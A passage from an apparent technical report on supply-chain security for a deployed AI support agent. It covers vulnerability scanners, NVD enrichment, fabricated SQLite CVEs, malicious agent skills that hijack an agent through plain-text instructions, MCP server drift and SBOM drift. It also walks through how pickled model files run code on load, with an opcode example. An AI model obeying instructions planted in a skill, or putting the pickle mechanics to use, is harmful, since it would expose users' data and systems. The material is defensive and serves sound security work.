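Trivy's documentation names a public source for every kind of package. For Python, its table lists only GitHub's database, though the same page also mentions GitLab's elsewhere. For C and C++, Trivy uses a community edition of GitLab's advisories that arrives a month late. Snyk combines public sources with its own research in one database, which may include entries the public databases lack, but outsiders will find it harder to trace a finding to its source.

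Trivy skips Linux packages that it recognizes as coming from third-party repositories, such as NVIDIA's, because the distribution's advisories don't cover them. An agent that runs a model on its own graphics card may well have installed libraries from NVIDIA's repository, and a clean Trivy report doesn't show whether those libraries have known vulnerabilities. Trivy recognizes third-party packages by rules of thumb, so it can also skip a legitimate vendor's package by mistake.

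### Distribution packages and backported fixes

Linux distributions often keep an old version of a program and add only the security fix, so that an update doesn't change anything else. Because of this practice, called backporting, a scanner that looks only at the original project's version numbers can report a fixed program as vulnerable.

Trivy's manual uses requests, a widely used Python package for web connections, to show how checking version numbers can produce a false alarm. In a Red Hat 8 base image, the package's own metadata lists version 2.20.0, and CVE-2023-32681 affects versions before 2.31.0. Red Hat had backported the fix to its revision 2.20.0-3, so a finding based on the package's metadata would be wrong.

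Trivy avoids the problem by choosing advisories according to how the package was installed. It uses only the distribution's advisories for packages installed by the distribution's package manager, and the advisories for PyPI for packages installed by pip. The shop's image could contain both kinds of Python package, and the same version number could be safe in one and vulnerable in the other. Trivy misses a flaw in a distribution package if the distribution publishes its advisory late or not at all. An optional "comprehensive" mode also considers the original project's advisories, but it produces more false alarms.

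Snyk's database likewise has separate entries for the packages of each major distribution. The requests package is a good test for a team choosing between scanners, because Red Hat has documented the correct result.

### Indirect dependencies and reachability

Both tools report flaws in indirect dependencies. Trivy labels each package as direct, indirect or unknown where the ecosystem provides that information, and it includes all of them by default. A user can shorten the list by restricting the scan to direct dependencies, but for the support agent this would hide any flaw in the certificates package that the HTTP library needs. Snyk builds a dependency graph from the manifest files, which helps a developer see which direct dependency brought in the flawed one.

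The presence of a vulnerable package doesn't establish reachability, which is whether the application can call the vulnerable code. GitHub's advisory for langchain-core lists twelve ways of using the package that expose an application. One is streaming events with version 1 of an interface whose version 2 isn't vulnerable. Two agents with identical lockfiles can therefore differ in whether they are exposed to the flaw.

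Trivy's manual page describes matching by package and version only, with no analysis of function calls. For some programming languages, Snyk offers reachability analysis, which looks for a path from the application's own code to the vulnerable function. Such a path is good evidence that a finding deserves attention, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the finding can be ignored for an agent than for ordinary software. GitHub considers fields in the model's response the most common way to attack the langchain-core flaw, and an analysis of function calls doesn't show what a model might write in those fields.

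### MCP servers and skills

If the image includes the Node.js server that sends the support agent's email, either Trivy or Snyk can match the server's npm packages against known vulnerabilities. This matching doesn't cover the server's tool descriptions or the text of the refund skill.

Snyk has a separate product, *Agent Scan*, that searches a computer for agents, MCP servers and skills, including the configurations of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and then examines the servers' tools, prompts and resources. It can also scan a single configuration file or skill. According to Rubinlake's review, also titled *Agent Scan*, the product combines fixed rules with language models acting as judges. Its findings are therefore closer to a reviewer's opinion than to a version match, and a language model may judge the same skill differently on different runs.

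Agent Scan is also riskier to run than Snyk's image scanner. Rubinlake points out that it starts a local MCP server with the command in the configuration file to read the server's tool descriptions. If the server is malicious, the scan runs its malicious code. The shop should therefore scan an unfamiliar server in an isolated environment with no customer data and as few keys as possible (the scan needs a Snyk token).

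Snyk's recommended command fetches the newest release of the scanner each time. This is convenient, but the malicious LiteLLM release got into a code editor the same way, through an unpinned dependency. Attackers have already used Trivy to gain access, so a scanner needs pinning as much as any other dependency.

### Why two scanners disagree about one image

SBOM generators produce widely different component lists for the same project, so scan results vary with the SBOM used. Scanners also produce different results from the same SBOM. Even Trivy's own results can vary, because its default and comprehensive modes treat uncertain cases differently.

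If an image contains Red Hat's patched copy of the requests package and a project file that declares another package only as "3.0 or later", Trivy reports nothing for either by default. It uses Red Hat's advisory for requests and skips the other package because the file gives no exact version. In comprehensive mode, Trivy may report the flaw that Red Hat has already fixed, and it treats the other package as version 3.0, the lowest allowed. Whether a finding for that package is real depends on which version pip installed.

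Scanners can also disagree about severity. Trivy uses the rating from the source that supplied the advisory, and turns to other ratings only if that one is missing. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates CVE-2023-0464 as high, but Red Hat rates it as low for its own packages, so Trivy shows "low" in a Red Hat image. The reasoning is that the danger depends on how the vendor compiled and configured the software, which the vendor knows best. A team that looks only at high and critical findings would see this CVE in a scanner that uses the NVD's rating, but not in Trivy.

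Settings also affect the results. Trivy has an option that hides vulnerabilities that the distribution has not fixed yet, which can make a report much shorter without making the image any safer.

Some scanners report more findings only because they count every advisory record instead of merging duplicate records of the same flaw. Results can also differ between tools from the same company. Snyk says its container and source scanners generally give the same results for an application, particularly when they use the same manifest files, but that the results can vary significantly.

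For these reasons, the number of findings is a poor measure of a scanner's quality. A fairer comparison is to run both scanners on the same SBOM, so that the remaining differences come from the advisories and settings, and then check a sample of the disagreements by hand.

### CVE, NVD, GitHub and OSV

Several organizations handle vulnerability data before it reaches a scanner. The CVE Program, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains with US government funding, assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities. Authorized vendors and researchers, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign them too. The resulting record may be too imprecise for a scanner to use.

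The NVD, which NIST runs, copies each new record, usually within an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" some of the records. According to the NVD, they classify the type of weakness, may add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and add product identifiers in a format called CPE. A CPE names a vendor and a product, for example "langchain" and "langchain_core", and a scanner that relies on CPEs has to work out which installed package the CPE refers to.

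GitHub's Advisory Database organizes its records by package ecosystem and name instead, so they fit the matching rule directly. OSV republishes GitHub's advisories alongside others in a common machine-readable format. As the langchain-core example showed, the quality of an OSV record depends on its source.

### NIST's narrower policy

For most of the NVD's history, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE. It gave up that aim on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but couldn't keep up with submissions.

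It now prioritizes three groups of vulnerabilities: those that CISA lists as already exploited, which it aims to enrich within one business day; those in software that the US federal government uses; and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. The definition includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data. Some agent components might qualify, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a framework like LangChain would.

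Other CVEs still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority and "not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into a similar category. It has stopped routinely adding its own severity score if the organization that submitted the CVE gave one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular CVE.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of CVEs disclosed that year had passed 100,000 by 18 November. NIST could have enriched fewer than half of them at its 2025 pace.

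The effect on the shop depends on its scanner. Trivy uses GitHub's advisories to find flaws in Python packages, so it can match langchain-core to a CVE even if NIST hasn't enriched the record. A scanner that relies on the NVD's CPEs may find no match for an unenriched record. The shop can check which source its scanner lists for each finding.

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should modernize the National Vulnerability Database. The request had 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). NIST wrote that periodic scanning, fixed priorities and manual repair were becoming inadequate, and that it wanted a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system. It had also started building an AI agent to help with enrichment (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age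 of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, called for structural changes to the whole CVE system.

Faster enrichment would not fix errors in the original records. In November 2026, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An old system caused the errors, and MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. A wrong publication time doesn't change which versions match, but it distorts any measure of how quickly a company responded.

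### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, security teams began to see new CVEs in SQLite, a small database engine that Python's standard library uses. Several had critical scores. The descriptions, almost all of them made up, linked to a newly created GitHub repository.

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports the security company JFrog's investigation of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account. JFrog found that 54 were completely fabricated and that the other described a real bug but had unverified CVE data attached. The advisories also covered an image-processing library and an audio library.

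Berger examined six of the SQLite entries in detail. The researchers downloaded the SQLite source code for the versions named, compiled it with a tool that detects memory errors, and ran the sample attack from each advisory. None of the attacks caused a crash. Three advisories also didn't match the source code. One attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers didn't write until two years after the version in question. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had 2,706 lines. A third said the flaw was fixed in a release in which the relevant file hadn't changed.

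JFrog also ran the texts through an AI detector, which classified them as machine-written. Such detectors are unreliable, but the case against the advisories doesn't depend on whether AI wrote them.

The six entries carried scores between 7.5 and 9.8. Red Hat first gave one of them the maximum of 10.0, then cut it to 7.6 a day later. The bug did not exist, but that score still rated it "high". A scanner that relies on the distribution's rating, as Trivy does, would not have avoided this error. According to Berger, anyone can submit a vulnerability and propose a score through MITRE's public form, and no later step requires anyone to reproduce the bug.

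Richard Hipp, the creator of SQLite, complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE seemed to accept CVEs from anyone without validation but required a lot of validation before removing one. MITRE has since rejected all the CVEs he disputed, SC Media reported.

The 54 false records are a tiny share of the year's total and were easy to disprove once somebody looked, but checking them takes people's time. Berger is particularly concerned about AI agents that repair vulnerabilities automatically, since an agent might try to patch a function that doesn't exist. Some of the checks that exposed the fakes are easy to automate. A program can test whether the named file, function and line exist in the named version, and whether the flaw appears on the project's own security page. Hipp says the Linux company SUSE gave many of the entries to the language model Claude, which classified them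 as fabricated.

### Components without an advisory

Even correct advisories cover only what someone has found and reported. Once an advisory names the bad version in a malicious release like LiteLLM's, a scanner can find every remaining copy, but the attacker may already have the keys by then.

Skills are even harder to scan because the harmful part may be ordinary prose. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can misuse an agent's files, shell and credentials through instructions alone, without exploiting a software flaw. Such a skill might have no dependencies for a scanner to list.

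*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the ClawHub registry, which found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. A researcher validated every finding. All but six appeared to come from a single campaign, so the percentage reflects one group's persistence more than the habits of skill authors in general. By 16 February 2026, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but their share had fallen to just under 8% because the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Some of the newer malicious skills posed as security scanners.

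Unit 42 also cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first weeks. The two companies analyzed different sets of skills, and both sell security products. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high for anyone to install skills without checking them.

Koi responded with a free tool that checks a skill against its list of known malicious skills before installation. The tool would have stopped the skills already on the list, but because it is another form of advisory matching, it will miss newly uploaded malicious skills that haven't been listed yet.

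For the support agent's email classifier, a scanner can check the version of the Python library that loads the model file against known vulnerabilities. Harmful instructions inside the file have no package name, version or CVE to match, so finding them requires examining the file's contents.

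## Keeping the SBOM consistent with production

SBOM drift is the difference between what the SBOM lists and what is running. If someone changes a running agent without updating its SBOM, later scans of that SBOM cover software that is no longer running.

### How a correct SBOM goes out of date

Rebuilding the support agent's image to fix a typo in a reply can also change the image's packages. This can happen even if the Dockerfile, which contains the build instructions, is the same as last month, because it installs the newest available versions. To measure how much such rebuilds change, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 72% still worked. Of the 1,096 images whose old and new package lists could be compared,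 half had version changes in at least 22.6% of their packages, and just 70 kept every version.

Pinning made little difference. Together, the recommended practices that Malka and colleagues tested explained only 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version, perhaps because the base images and Linux package managers had changed too. A team that rebuilds every week will see smaller changes each time, but if it keeps using the old SBOM, the SBOM will become less accurate with each rebuild.

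A moved image tag has a similar effect, because a server that downloads the image after the move runs different files from one that downloaded it before. Most of these moves are routine, but the attackers in the Trivy incident also moved release tags.

A rebuild or a moved tag results in a different image digest, but a change made inside a running container does not. For example, an engineer may upgrade a library by hand to fix an urgent vulnerability. The SBOM then still lists the old version, and the vulnerability returns when a new container, started from the old image, replaces the patched one.

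The support agent's order-database server also changes without notice if its launcher downloads the newest release at every start. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes this as common practice. An agent with shell access can also install a package to finish a task. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications required a person to approve a tool call before it ran. In the others, an agent with a suitable tool could install a package without anyone seeing the request.

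Models can also stop matching the SBOM. If the agent loads its email classifier from a branch such as "main", it gets the publisher's latest file. Naming a specific commit prevents this. The large language model that writes the replies is harder to keep at one version, since the provider can change the weights behind a model name without the shop downloading anything.

Remote MCP servers raise the same problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had made changes that left their identifiers the same. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host under the same registry name. Some of these changes may be harmless. The 40.6% probably includes many minor edits to descriptions, and a developer may have ordinary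 reasons to switch hosts. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the study couldn't count changes to what the tools do.

Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, argues that coding assistants and agents routinely add dependencies that never reach an SBOM. According to LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act*, speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague considered the SBOM checks in the EU law already outdated because of generative AI.

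The best field evidence points to an older cause, the scripts that set up servers. In *Software Dark Matter*, Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026) compared the files on production servers at a software company with about 9,000 engineers against the company's stored SBOMs and the operating system's package records. Most of the unrecorded files came from setup scripts, which downloaded programs and configuration from other machines after the build. Some of those machines had since gone offline, so nobody could establish where the files came from. The study gives no drift rate, but the company's environment was well run, with central scanning and stored build records, so smaller firms are unlikely to do better.

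### Measuring drift

Let *S* be the set of components the SBOM lists and *R* the set the shop observes running. Two components count as the same only if their names, ecosystems and versions all match. Suppose the support agent's SBOM lists 200 components, an inventory finds 205, and 190 appear in both.

| Set | Meaning | Components |
|---|---|---|
| *S* ∩ *R* | Listed and running | 190 |
| *R* − *S* | Unrecorded: running but not listed | 15 |
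| *S* − *R* | Stale: listed but not running | 10 |
| *S* ∪ *R* | In at least one of the lists | 215 |

The agreement between the lists is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

*agreement = |S ∩ R| ÷ |S ∪ R| = 190 ÷ 215 = 88.4%*

A scanner that reads the SBOM never looks up the 15 unrecorded components, so it misses their vulnerabilities. It may also raise false alarms about the 10 stale components, which are no longer in production. The shop should look at the unrecorded components first, because a missed vulnerability can stay open for months, whereas a false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon.

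Radanliev and colleagues ran into this problem while testing their own tools. A scan of a project's directory reported a vulnerability in version 2.7.1 of torch, a deep-learning library, but a scan of the project's SBOM found none. The two scans covered different sets of packages.

Reddypalle and colleagues report larger figures for plugins for Jenkins, a server that automates software builds. They searched the plugins for 20 families of widely exploited libraries and found 648 vulnerable copies. A scanner that relied on the plugins' declared dependencies would have missed 54.6% of these copies, because the declarations either omitted the library or listed a safe version.

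A version change counts in both groups. If the SBOM lists version 1.6.0 of the gateway's HTTP library but an old container still runs 1.4.0, then 1.6.0 is stale and 1.4.0 is unrecorded. The scanner checks 1.6.0, finds that it contains the fix, and misses the flaw in 1.4.0. If the example includes eight such version changes, the 25 entries in the two groups come from 17 events: eight version changes, seven additions and two removals. Matching by name alone would raise the agreement to 198 ÷ 207, or 95.7%, but it would hide the version differences that determine whether an advisory applies.

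The double counting also affects comparisons with published figures. Malka and colleagues counted each package with a changed version once, while the agreement measure defined here counts it twice. If 22.6% of an image's packages change version and nothing else differs, the agreement is 77.4 ÷ 122.6, or 63.1%.

The percentage weights every component equally, so a missing time-zone data package lowers it as much as a missing MCP server that can read every customer's email. The percentage is useful for tracking one system over time, but an engineer needs the two lists of differences.

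*Mind the Gap* (2026) recommends keeping both a development SBOM, which includes build and test tools, and a deployment SBOM, which describes what runs in production. The development SBOM is useful because attackers also target build tools. However, the shop should use the deployment SBOM to measure drift, because otherwise every test library will look stale. It should also produce both lists with the same version of the same generator, because different generators' output varies so much for identical software.

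### From the build to the deployment check

The shop can prevent some drift and detect much of the rest with a fixed sequence of steps.

| Step | Example of a tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build the image | Docker | An image with a digest |
| List its components | Trivy or Syft | The SBOM, *S* |
| Bind the list to the digest and sign it | in-toto format, Cosign | An attestation |
| Verify at deployment | Kyverno | The image starts or the cluster refuses it |
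| Take inventory at run time | Trivy Operator, plus file monitoring | The observed list, *R* |
| Compare | Dependency-Track to store the lists, and a short script | Unrecorded and stale components |
| Rebuild or correct the record | The build system | A new image or a new SBOM |

The build is the easiest place to control what goes into an image. At an industry meeting summarized in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a participant wanted to bring back "hermetic" builds, in which the build system fetches the components on a declared list and then works offline. An undeclared download makes such a build fail instead of ending up in the image. Other participants replied that hermetic builds are a challenge to set up. A complete lockfile with checksums gives the shop part of the benefit for its Python packages, but it doesn't stop a build script from downloading a program from a website.

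The SBOM should come from the finished image. Reichmann and colleagues point out that an SBOM made from source code describes a software project, while one made during the build describes the resulting files. Only an SBOM made during the build can match a particular image digest.

An attestation, a signed statement about a software artifact, creates that link. The in-toto framework defines a format for attestations that includes the image's digest, the type of statement and the content, which here is the SBOM. The build system signs them together, for example with Cosign, and the registry stores the attestation beside the image. The shop can't put the SBOM inside the image after computing the digest, because the extra file would change the digest.

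Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which distributes them across a group of servers called a cluster. Before Kubernetes starts a container, it can check the image with a policy tool such as Kyverno. The shop's policy might require that the deployment identifies the image by digest and that this digest has an SBOM attestation signed by the shop's build system. If somebody moves a tag to an unknown image, the new digest has no valid attestation, so the cluster won't start the image.

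The signature proves who issued the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. If the generator misses a C library that a developer copied into the project, the build system will still sign the incomplete list, and the deployment check will pass. Attackers who control the build system can also sign any SBOM they choose.

Reddypalle and colleagues attribute many omissions from SBOMs to the way generators work: they reconstruct the software's contents after the build, from package records that were never meant to be complete. They favour recording the build as it runs. Witness, an implementation of in-toto, makes such records, and SBOMit uses them to produce SBOMs. This should catch a program that a build script downloads, which leaves no package record, but it can't cover anything that happens after deployment.

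### Taking inventory of what runs

Trivy Operator runs inside a Kubernetes cluster. According to Trivy's documentation, it watches for changes and can start a scan when a new Pod (a group of one or more containers that run together) appears. Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanners* says the operator finds and scans all images in use, including those of the cluster's own system programs. Trivy's *Kubernetes-native security toolkit* says it can also generate SBOMs for the workloads.

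This reveals an old image still running on a forgotten server. But the operator scans the image a container started from, which doesn't include a package the agent installed an hour later. The shop would get a list that matches its SBOM even though the container has drifted.

To see later changes, the shop has to examine the actual files in the containers. Reddypalle and colleagues used records from the company's endpoint security monitoring software, which logs the path, hash and timestamps of files on each machine. For every server, they listed the files that no package record or SBOM accounted for and the expected files that were missing or had the wrong hash. They had to filter out logs, caches and temporary files, which change constantly.

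Comparing files also avoids a problem with comparing two SBOMs. If the same generator produces *S* and *R*, any component it can't recognize is missing from both, so the two can match 100% even though neither is complete. Reddypalle and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public registry, in which 51% contained manually installed packages. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations, and 22.7% of the packages that ran went unidentified.

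MCP servers are hard to find. Majeed and colleagues report that 85.2% of the applications keep their list of servers in a file, but most of them use different file names. One application, ChatMCP, uses a file on desktop and the browser's local storage on the web. An inventory program that searches for one standard file name will therefore miss many servers. Watching which processes the agent starts and which addresses it contacts is more work but doesn't depend on file names.

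Once the shop has found a server, it should also check whether the tools have changed. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a server has not changed since it was approved. The shop can instead compare a digest of the server's current tool definitions with the one in its AI-BOM, and should require a new approval if they differ. This check misses changes to a remote server's code that leave the tool definitions the same.

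For the hosted language model, the shop can log the model name that the API returns and regularly send the same set of test emails. If the replies suddenly shift, the shop has reason to ask the provider what has changed. The shift doesn't prove that the model changed, because the same model can answer the same email differently.

The shop has to decide whether *R* contains all installed components or only those that have loaded. Suppose all 200 listed components are installed but only 120 have loaded so far. If *R* contains only the loaded ones, the agreement is 60% even though nothing has drifted. The installed list is therefore better for measuring drift. The loaded list is more useful for deciding which findings to handle first, as long as nobody assumes an unloaded library is harmless. Because a run-time list describes only one machine, each server needs its own comparison.

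Short-lived containers are also hard to inventory. If the inventory runs every night and the agent starts a container for ten minutes at noon to run a script, the inventory will miss it. Starting a scan whenever a Pod appears narrows the gap, but the record may not last. Trivy Operator deletes a report when the workload it describes is deleted. STFC's *Vulnerability Scanning on Kubernetes* adds that the operator keeps reports for only 24 hours by default before a new scan replaces them. An investigator who needs to know a month later what ran in the container will need a copy stored elsewhere.

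Coverage can also depend on a setting. SUSE's *Scanning Workloads* describes a scanner that covers all namespaces (divisions of a cluster) unless an administrator restricts it to some of them. If the support agent runs in an excluded namespace, the scanner will not report on it.

### Rebuilding or correcting the record

Each difference needs a decision. Reddypalle and colleagues suggest adding the component to the SBOM, removing it from the system, or accepting it as a known gap. The company in their study turned unrecorded files into proper packages, deleted unnecessary ones and added a similar comparison to its server setup process.

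If the support agent's container is running the intended software and the SBOM is wrong, for instance because the generator missed a library, the shop should correct only the SBOM. If the container has changed since it started, the shop should usually rebuild the image. The emergency patch belongs in the lockfile, so that the next container has it too, and the order-database server belongs in the image at a fixed version. If nobody can explain a package, the shop should preserve a copy of the container for investigation and replace it. Adding the unexplained package to the SBOM would raise the agreement to 100% and make possibly malicious software look approved.

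The shop can also prevent many of these changes. Kubernetes can start a container with a read-only file system, which stops a launcher or an agent from installing packages in most places. An agent that has to install packages can use a separate, temporary container without the shop's keys. The shop would treat drift there as normal and record what the agent installed.

A company that sells an agent as a product has a legal reason to keep these records accurate. Trent notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer whose SBOM lists the wrong version of a component may not realize that its product contains an exploited flaw.

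### An evaluation of agentic AIBOMs

In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev and colleagues automate much of this process with three programs, which they call agents. The first lists the environment before a job starts. The second monitors which libraries load during the job, and the third assesses whether each known vulnerability matters under those conditions. The third agent records the result as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable record of whether a vulnerability affects a product. The system takes snapshots at the start, after the dependencies are in place and just before the job writes its output, and then merges them.

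Despite their names, the programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model. The one called "MCP" is a "Model-Container Profiler", which is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol.

The researchers tested the system in a controlled research environment on three data-analysis tasks: anonymizing data, processing tables, and training simple statistical models. They ran each task twice and checked how closely the second run matched the first. They compared the system with ReproZip, which packages an experiment so others can rerun it; SciUnit, which tests scientific models; and ProvStore, which stores records of where data came from.

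| System | Overall score | Identical output | Equivalent output | Same environment | Extra CPU load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AIBOM | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% | about 4% |
| ReproZip | 87.4% | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% | about 12% |
| SciUnit | 73.2% | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% | about 5% |
| ProvStore | 61.8% | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% | about 2% |

The overall score is not a fair comparison because it includes whether the vulnerability statements match, and the other three systems don't produce any. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore also report the separate scores. ProvStore's overall score is also higher than all of its separate scores, so it can't be an average of them. The separate scores are more informative, and ReproZip comes fairly close on reproducing the environment.

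None of these scores measures SBOM drift. The paper does define two suitable measures, based on which libraries actually loaded. One is the share of loaded components that the SBOM omits, and the other is the share of listed components that never loaded. If all 205 running components in the shop's example had loaded, these rates would be 7.3% (15 of 205) and 5.0% (10 of 200). But the paper reports no values for either rate. None of the three comparison systems generates SBOMs, so the results also can't show how much better the system is than rerunning an ordinary generator after each change.

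The researchers also ran an ablation, removing one program at a time. Without the first, the share of missed components rose by 14%, though the paper doesn't give the starting value or make clear whether these are percentage points. The paper gives no figures for the other two results. Without the second program, the system missed libraries that loaded late, and without the third, reviewers got a plain list of CVEs. This confirms that each program does its job, but a simpler script might do it too. The paper would need to compare the programs with such a script to support its claim that ordinary automation could not replace them.

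Radanliev and colleagues report a similar 98.7% reproducibility for their cancer-prediction pipeline. All these tests used short jobs that should give the same result every time. A support agent, by contrast, runs for weeks, acts on messages from strangers and contacts servers that other people control. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* mentions five workloads in its limitations section, including some on graphics processors, but notes that the experiments did not cover very long-running jobs or mixed-language builds with custom tools.

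The system shows its findings to a reviewer and doesn't yet block jobs because of vulnerabilities. The shop could easily copy its rule that a person must decide what happens next if more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash. In the shop's example, 10 of the 200 listed components (5%) are missing, so an engineer would have to look. But the rule wouldn't count the 15 unrecorded components, so the shop would need a second rule for them.

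## Why a pickled model file can run code

An SBOM that matches production shows that the support agent loads the email classifier the shop approved, but not whether the file is safe to load. If the publisher saved the classifier with pickle, Python has to run the file as a small program to load the model.

### Why data alone is not enough

JSON, a common text format, can hold a list of numbers or a customer's name, and a program that reads it only has to copy the values into memory. But many Python objects belong to classes that programmers have written, which define what the objects can do, and JSON can't represent these objects by default.

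According to the official documentation for Python's *pickle* module, a pickle file contains an object's own data but only the name of its class, so the program loading the file has to import the class by that name. Functions are also stored by name, without their code. Python's developers chose this design so that programmers could fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the older version.

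A pickle therefore needs at least one instruction, "import this class", and often several more. The documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save the open file, so the class saves the file's name and the current line number. Loading the object then runs code for a legitimate purpose, to reopen the file and skip ahead to that line.

By default, pickle doesn't limit which code a file can run when it is loaded. It imports any class or function named in the file, even one unrelated to the saved object.

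### The pickle machine

Python loads these files with a simple virtual machine, usually called the pickle machine. The comments in Android's copy of pickletools, Python's module for inspecting pickles, describe how it works. A pickle is a sequence of instructions called opcodes, some followed by a value such as a piece of text. The machine executes each opcode once, from first to last, until it reaches STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

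The machine keeps its objects in two places, a stack and a memo. Most opcodes put an object on top of the stack or take objects off the top. The memo is a numbered list of objects that the machine may reuse. If a saved list contains the same object twice, the memo lets the machine build that object once and refer to it in both positions.

A pickle can call Python code through the REDUCE opcode, which takes a callable (a function or class that Python can invoke) and its arguments from the stack and invokes it. The callable is ordinary Python and can contain all the loops and conditions that the machine lacks. According to the comments, the machine also has no function calls, but this is true only in the sense that a pickle can't define functions of its own.

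*Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a pickle that never uses REDUCE may still be dangerous if it imports a module, because Python runs a module's code when importing it. The module must already be on the computer, which makes this less useful to an attacker than a direct call.

### A file that prints one word

Suppose a pickle prints "hello" when Python loads it. The table shows the stack as Python reads the file, with the top on the right.

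| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "builtins" | Pushes a string, the name of a module | "builtins" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "print" | Pushes a string, the name of a function | "builtins", "print" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both strings, imports the function they name and pushes it | the function print |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "hello" | Pushes a string | the function print, "hello" |
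| TUPLE1 | Takes the top item and puts it in a tuple, a fixed list of values | the function print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes the function and the tuple, calls the function and pushes what it returns | None |
| STOP | Takes the top item and returns it as the result | empty |

The table leaves out the first two opcodes, which give the format's version and the length of the data. It also leaves out the MEMOIZE opcodes, which copy the top of the stack into the memo without changing the stack. The complete file is 45 bytes long.

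The word appears on the screen when REDUCE runs. The print function doesn't return anything, which Python represents as None, so the loading program receives None as its "object". The file supplies only text until STACK_GLOBAL, which turns two words into a working function and would do the same with the name of any other function.

When writing a file, pickle calls the `__reduce__` method of any object it has no special opcodes for, to get instructions for rebuilding that object. The method normally returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, sometimes with further items such as the object's saved state. Pickle writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, followed by REDUCE. For the file in the table, the method returned the function `print` and the tuple `("hello",)`. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a benign example, a class for model weights whose method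 returns a function that reads the weights from disk.

`__reduce__` runs on the computer of the person who saves the file. Its code doesn't go into the file, and the loading computer doesn't need the class that defined it. A person can also write the opcodes by hand, without any class. Reviewing a model library's source code therefore shows what its legitimate files should contain, but not what is in the particular file that the shop downloaded.

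### Inside a PyTorch file

PyTorch, the library behind most published neural networks, uses pickle in its standard save function. A model consists mainly of tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and pickle is an awkward place for gigabytes of numbers. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has therefore saved models as a ZIP archive that keeps the numbers separate. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017) gives this layout, here with short explanations added:

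```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl      the pickle
├── byteorder     the byte order of the computer that saved the file
├── data/
│   ├── 0         raw numbers
│   ├── 1         raw numbers
│   └── ...
└── version       the version of the format
```

The files in the data folder hold the model's weights and can't run code by themselves. The pickle, data.pkl, holds the rest, such as the name and shape of each tensor. It stores a reference called a persistent ID in place of each tensor's weights, which the loading program looks up.

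When the support agent starts, it calls torch.load, which runs data.pkl through the pickle machine. At each persistent ID, PyTorch finds the matching numbers in the data folder. The pickle then calls a PyTorch function that combines the numbers and the shape into a tensor. Even a harmless model file calls functions while loading, so finding REDUCE in a file isn't suspicious.

Any code hidden in data.pkl has run by the time torch.load finishes, before the agent copies the weights into the model with load_state_dict and classifies its first email. A developer who loads a model just to count its layers is therefore as exposed as one who puts it into production.

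PyTorch recommends saving only the "state dict", a dictionary of the weights and their names, instead of the whole model object. This avoids compatibility problems, but PyTorch pickles the dictionary too, so a file described as "weights only" can still contain instructions. Since version 2.6, torch.load has by default limited which functions a pickle can call. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories.

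The archive also stores a checksum for each entry by default. The checksum detects damage during a download, but anyone who replaces data.pkl can write a new one that matches.

### A model that works normally

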